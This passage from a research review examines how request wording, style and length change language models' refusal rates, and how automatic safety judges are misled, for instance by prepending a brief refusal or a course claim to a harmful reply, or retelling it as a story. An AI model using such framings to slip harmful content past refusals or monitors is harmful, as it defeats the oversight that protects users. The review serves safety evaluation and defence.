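This is the closest the published work comes to measuring the effect of a few extra words, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Without its opening phrase, a request may be only a noun phrase, such as "healthy snacks", and the model may define it or ask what the user wants. Some of the lower compliance could therefore come from unclear requests rather than better judgment of harm.

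#### Extra words that carry information

Added words can also make refusals more likely. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) rewrote requests for help with research misconduct, such as misreporting how a study was done, changing one feature in each rewrite. A second model checked the changes, and only 116 of the 200 selected requests produced a usable rewrite. When asked directly, the eight tested models still recognized at least 94% of the rewrites as misconduct.

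| Change to the request | Requests | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable, instead of asking for it | 32 | 52 | 88 |
| States the facts that the result would hide | 32 | 49 | 65 |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| Gives a better document as the goal, instead of misleading people | 13 | 44 | 41 |

The second and third changes make a request longer and more explicit, and both increased refusals. If length itself weakened safeguards, these changes should have reduced refusals, unless the added information had a stronger effect than the length. The last change made no clear difference, but the test used only 13 requests and could have missed a real effect.

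The first change had the largest effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%. Questions lowered refusals in Klerings and colleagues' grammar study, but those questions still asked for the harmful content, whereas these ask for an opinion about an act. "No, that would be misconduct" is a natural answer to such a question, and the judge could reasonably count it as a refusal. The rise therefore shows that models respond to what someone asks for, but it is little evidence of how phrasing the same request as a question affects refusals.

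*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) separates content from wording more carefully. Small models refused more requests about criminal cases when an opening sentence said that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. The researchers then reworded those openings without changing their length or style. For Llama, the number of refusals out of 200 hardly changed (11 and 12 for the lawyer, 15 and 16 for the court). For Apertus, it rose from 34 to 57 for the lawyer and from 29 to 55 for the court. Both wordings produced more refusals than no opening, so the claim of authority matters, but its wording can matter too.

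#### Length in the training examples

Models may also handle some request lengths better because they saw more examples of them in training, much as with commands. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training a model to refuse political requests. When the researchers controlled the lengths of the training prompts, the model refused more of these requests at every length. The increase was largest for short prompts and smaller for prompts over 15 words, which the original training data had covered better. The experiment measured how well a model learned one kind of refusal. It does not show that short requests are generally more or less likely to get past a safeguard.

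### Repairs for sensitivity to wording

Several of these studies suggest making safety training more varied. Xiao and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions in one style, such as lists or poems, made it much more likely to answer harmful requests in that style. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of safety examples in the same styles as the ordinary instructions. Across three models and six styles, it preserved safety better than five other defences.

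Defences designed for other weaknesses help less. Klerings and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. On Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the gap between the worst grammatical form and the imperative only from 25 to 19 points.

An operator who can't retrain a model can reword the user's request. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 put each request into a neutral style before the tested model saw it. On HarmBench, the average harmful compliance rate fell from 36.1% for the free rewrites to 11.0%, close to the 10.4% for the original wording. The 36.1% figure probably counts the best of 11 styles, so the benefit for any one request would be smaller. The method also requires an extra model call for every message and could remove context that makes a request harmless.

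A simpler option is for the operator to tell the model to consider a request before answering it. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models recognized 91% of the most subtly worded misconduct requests when asked to judge them, but refused only 33% when asked to carry them out. Telling the models to state first whether a request would assist misconduct raised refusals across all misconduct requests from 58% to 87%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 56 to 81 points. A list of research-integrity principles worked almost as well. The gains varied widely between models. On the most subtly worded requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusals rose from 8.5% to 86%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 5.6% to 31.1%.

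## How style and length mislead the judges that score safety tests

Most of the harmful compliance rates in the previous sections came from automatic judges, because people cannot read thousands of replies quickly or cheaply. A long or unusual request may get a longer reply, a more literary one, or one with more warnings. If a judge makes more mistakes on such replies, a study can report a false effect of request length or miss a real one.

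### How a judge can create an effect of length

Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 20% of short prompts and 20% of long ones, and its replies to the long prompts are longer. The judge never flags a harmless reply, but it misses 5% of the harmful short replies and 25% of the harmful long ones. The study therefore reports harmful replies to 19% of the short prompts and 15% of the long ones, and a reader concludes that long prompts make the assistant safer. The same errors could also hide a real danger, because if long prompts raised the true rate to 25%, the study would still report about 19% for both kinds.

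Most judges also raise false alarms. If a judge flags a share d of the harmful replies and a share f of the harmless ones, then

reported rate = f + (d − f) × true rate

The term d − f is the judge's own harm gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula and reverse it to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

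For the long prompts in the example, this gives 15% / 0.75 = 20%.

Real error rates can be much higher than these invented ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a combination of judges that missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those errors, an assistant that gave hazardous replies 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 47%, and one that gave them 10% of the time would have a reported rate of 42%. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference, which should cancel some of the shared error. The paper warns that the error may differ between attacks and experimental conditions, in which case it will not cancel fully.

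The correction has the same weakness if researchers measure d and f only once. In the example, if they checked the judge on short replies and used d = 95% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 20% and 15.8%, so the false difference would grow slightly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with biology questions. The judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and using the same correction for both models put them in the wrong order with high confidence.

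### Replies retold as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone changes a verdict. They told a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories without changing the meaning or leaving out any information. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each of four judges missed and the percentage of harmless ones it flagged.

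| Judge | Missed: original | Missed: bullet points | Missed: news | Missed: story | False alarms: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 22 → 14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 10 → 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 → 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 → 6 |

The story style raised the HarmBench classifier's missed-harm rate by 24 points, or 12 more of the 50 harmful replies. Part of this increase came from a general shift towards "safe" verdicts, since the classifier's false alarms also fell. But its harm gap still shrank from 66 points to 50. Bullet points made all four judges more accurate by one or two replies out of 100, which could be chance.

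The stories may also have been longer than the original replies. Eiras and colleagues did not report lengths, but in the one example they printed, the story is more than twice as long as the original. Their result shows that rewriting a reply can mislead a judge, but it does not separate the effect of style from the effect of length.

The study of grammatical forms in the previous section used WildGuard as its judge, so WildGuard's errors could affect its results. If hypothetical requests, such as conditional ones, tend to get more story-like replies, WildGuard would miss more of the harm in those replies and report too little compliance. This bias probably doesn't explain the study's main finding, that models complied most often with conditional requests, because it would make compliance with those requests look lower.

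### Adding text around an unchanged reply

Rewriting a reply might remove some of its harmful detail, so a changed verdict could be correct. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by leaving every reply unchanged and adding a short fixed passage before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench's public collection. Six of the nine passages, or framings, made a harmful reply sound safer, and the other three made a refusal sound more dangerous.

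All nine framings left the harmful content intact. Five added only tone, such as a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics or a closing lecture. The other four added a claim, such as a brief refusal before the harmful answer or a statement that the material was for a course. A critic could argue that a judge may reasonably react to a claim because it changes what the message says, but that objection does not apply to the tone-only framings.

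The researchers tested eight judges. One was a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, and two were the same model, GPT-4o mini, with different grading instructions. For each judge and framing, they measured how many of the judge's originally correct verdicts changed. They also measured each judge's noise floor by having it score the same replies three times. The table shows the largest effect on harmful replies, in percent, for the seven judges that are language models.

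| Judge | Noise floor | Largest change, tone only | Largest change, added claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 0.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only instructions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

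The framings barely changed most judges' verdicts, but two judges had different serious weaknesses. The brief refusal changed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The claim about a course changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts and only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's. No framing changed gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts by more than its noise floor, on harmful replies or on refusals. DeepSeek contradicted itself more often than any framing changed its verdict, so its results show only that it is a noisy judge.

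There is weaker evidence that tone alone misleads judges. Tone-only framings changed an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while framings that added a claim changed 6.2% and 5.3%. The tone-only rates are several times the noise floors, but no single tone-only framing produced a significant shift towards "safe" after correction for multiple tests. Some made judges stricter. With a disclaimer in front, Claude caught 10 harmful replies it had missed before and still caught all those it had caught before.

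Scoring each reply several times does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts on each reply, but the brief refusal still changed 18.2% of GPT-4o mini's final verdicts. The framing also made that judge less consistent. Its repeated verdicts differed on 10.0% of the framed replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals.

The error rate also varied by assistant and subject. The brief refusal changed GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 39% of the harmful replies from Vicuna 13B and on 8% of those from GPT-4. In a study comparing these two assistants, the judge's bias could look like a difference in safety. Across subjects, the rate ranged from 46% for disinformation to zero for malware, although there were only 17 malware replies.

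Human annotators confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were errors by the judge. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One annotator was a study author. The other worked in the same laboratory and checked only 40 of the 145 items in the full sample.

### The judge's instructions

The two versions of GPT-4o mini differed only in their grading instructions. The general version already told the model to judge content instead of tone, and warned that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. The shorter, content-only version told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. Switching to the content-only version reduced the effect of the brief refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%.

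That is a large improvement for a simple change, but the test covered only one model and one set of instructions. The content-only version also erred slightly in the other direction. When a lecture about danger followed a harmless refusal, it changed 2.3% of its correct "safe" verdicts to "unsafe", compared with 0.4% for the general version.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use them to grade six assistants' replies to 400 HarmBench requests. Some sets asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and others for an overall verdict, and half told the model to act as an expert.

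DeepSeek V3's harmful compliance rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Most of that 24.2-point range came from phrasing, since the rate still varied by up to 20.1 points among instructions that asked for the same kind of analysis in the same role. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

Copyright requests explain much of the variation. They made up a quarter of the test set, and their average rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. If a study of request length left out copyright requests, its results would probably depend much less on the judge's phrasing.

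A study's results still depend on the judge's instructions even when those instructions stay the same throughout. The difference between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 was 5.0 points with one set of instructions and 15.3 with another, for the same replies. The difference between short and long requests could change in the same way. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which instructions were most accurate.

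### Length itself

None of these experiments varied length alone, though the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the length of their framings was not the main cause of the changed verdicts. The disclaimer was longer than the brief refusal and also came before the reply, but it changed only 2.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts.

Eiras and colleagues tested the effect of length by following each harmful reply with a long passage that declined the request and explained the need for caution. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies without the passage, 24% with it, and 94% when they extended it to at least 8,000 characters. With the shorter passage, WildGuard missed every harmful reply, while ShieldGemma missed 28%, down from 50%. The jump to 94% resembles the way guard models fail to detect harmful passages in long inputs. But the added text was a refusal, so lengthening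 it also added evidence of refusing. Adding neutral text instead would have separated the effect of length from the effect of refusal.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer. Rewording one reply to make it longer without changing its meaning moved the judges' preferences between assistants by less than 2.5 points. Adding an apology to the start of a reply moved them by up to 15 points, usually in favour of the apologetic reply. When judges compared a reply with a longer version of itself, most either saw little difference or preferred the shorter one. Because the judges chose between two replies, the results do not show how often a judge would miss harm when grading one reply at a time.

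The effect of length also varies among judges of general quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges preferred answers padded with filler, while a Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded ones. All four usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete, so a preference for longer answers is not always a bias.

#### Long refusals and padded refusals

The same distinction helps explain two results about refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained models to explain their refusals instead of repeating a stock phrase. The explained refusals averaged 71 words and the stock ones 17, so the researchers checked whether their judge scored refusals as safer just because they were longer. Across 998 refusals, longer ones tended to score as slightly more harmful (a correlation of 0.21). The researchers then gave the judge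 a short refusal and a padded, content-free one for each of a set of harmful requests. Both kinds got the safest score, so padding brought no observed advantage.

Both results can hold because real refusals differ in more than length. Longer ones may add general information about the topic, which the judge is instructed to rank as slightly less safe than simply declining. Padding adds no such information, so the judge may have responded to content that tends to appear in longer refusals. The averages fit this explanation, since refusals with explanations were four times as long as stock refusals but had the same mean score, 1.09 on a scale from 1 to 5.

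The correlation is also weak. It accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores, and all of that variation comes from about 37 replies, because 96.3% of the refusals got the safest score. In the padding test, the short refusals already had the best possible score, so padding could not have improved it. The test does show that empty words did not make a refusal look harmful. Neither check included harmful answers, so neither shows whether this judge misses more harm in long answers, the error in the invented example.

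### What to report about the judge

A study of request length should report the judge's missed-harm and false-alarm rates separately for short and long requests, using replies labelled by people. The sample has to include replies the judge called safe, because those contain the missed harm. To tell a 5% missed-harm rate from a 25% one, researchers would need about 50 harmful replies in each group. If 20% of replies are harmful, that means labelling about 250 random replies per group. They can then correct each group's compliance rate using its own error rates and give an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those rates.

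Agreement among several judges cannot replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. Their accuracy also depended on which assistant wrote the reply and which attack produced it, so one overall accuracy figure would not reveal a bias related to request length.

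The report should also give the judge's exact version and full instructions, and state what text the judge receives. If it receives the request as well as the reply, researchers can give it the same short statement of the request in both groups, so that padding does not lengthen its input. They should publish each group's average reply length and the share of replies that begin with an apology or a disclaimer. A large difference in either would be a reason to label more replies by hand.

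Finally, researchers can regrade all the replies with content-only instructions and at least one other phrasing, and report how much the difference between short and long requests changes. They should also measure the judge's noise floor separately for each group, since GPT-4o mini was 20 times less consistent on replies with one framing than on the same replies without it.
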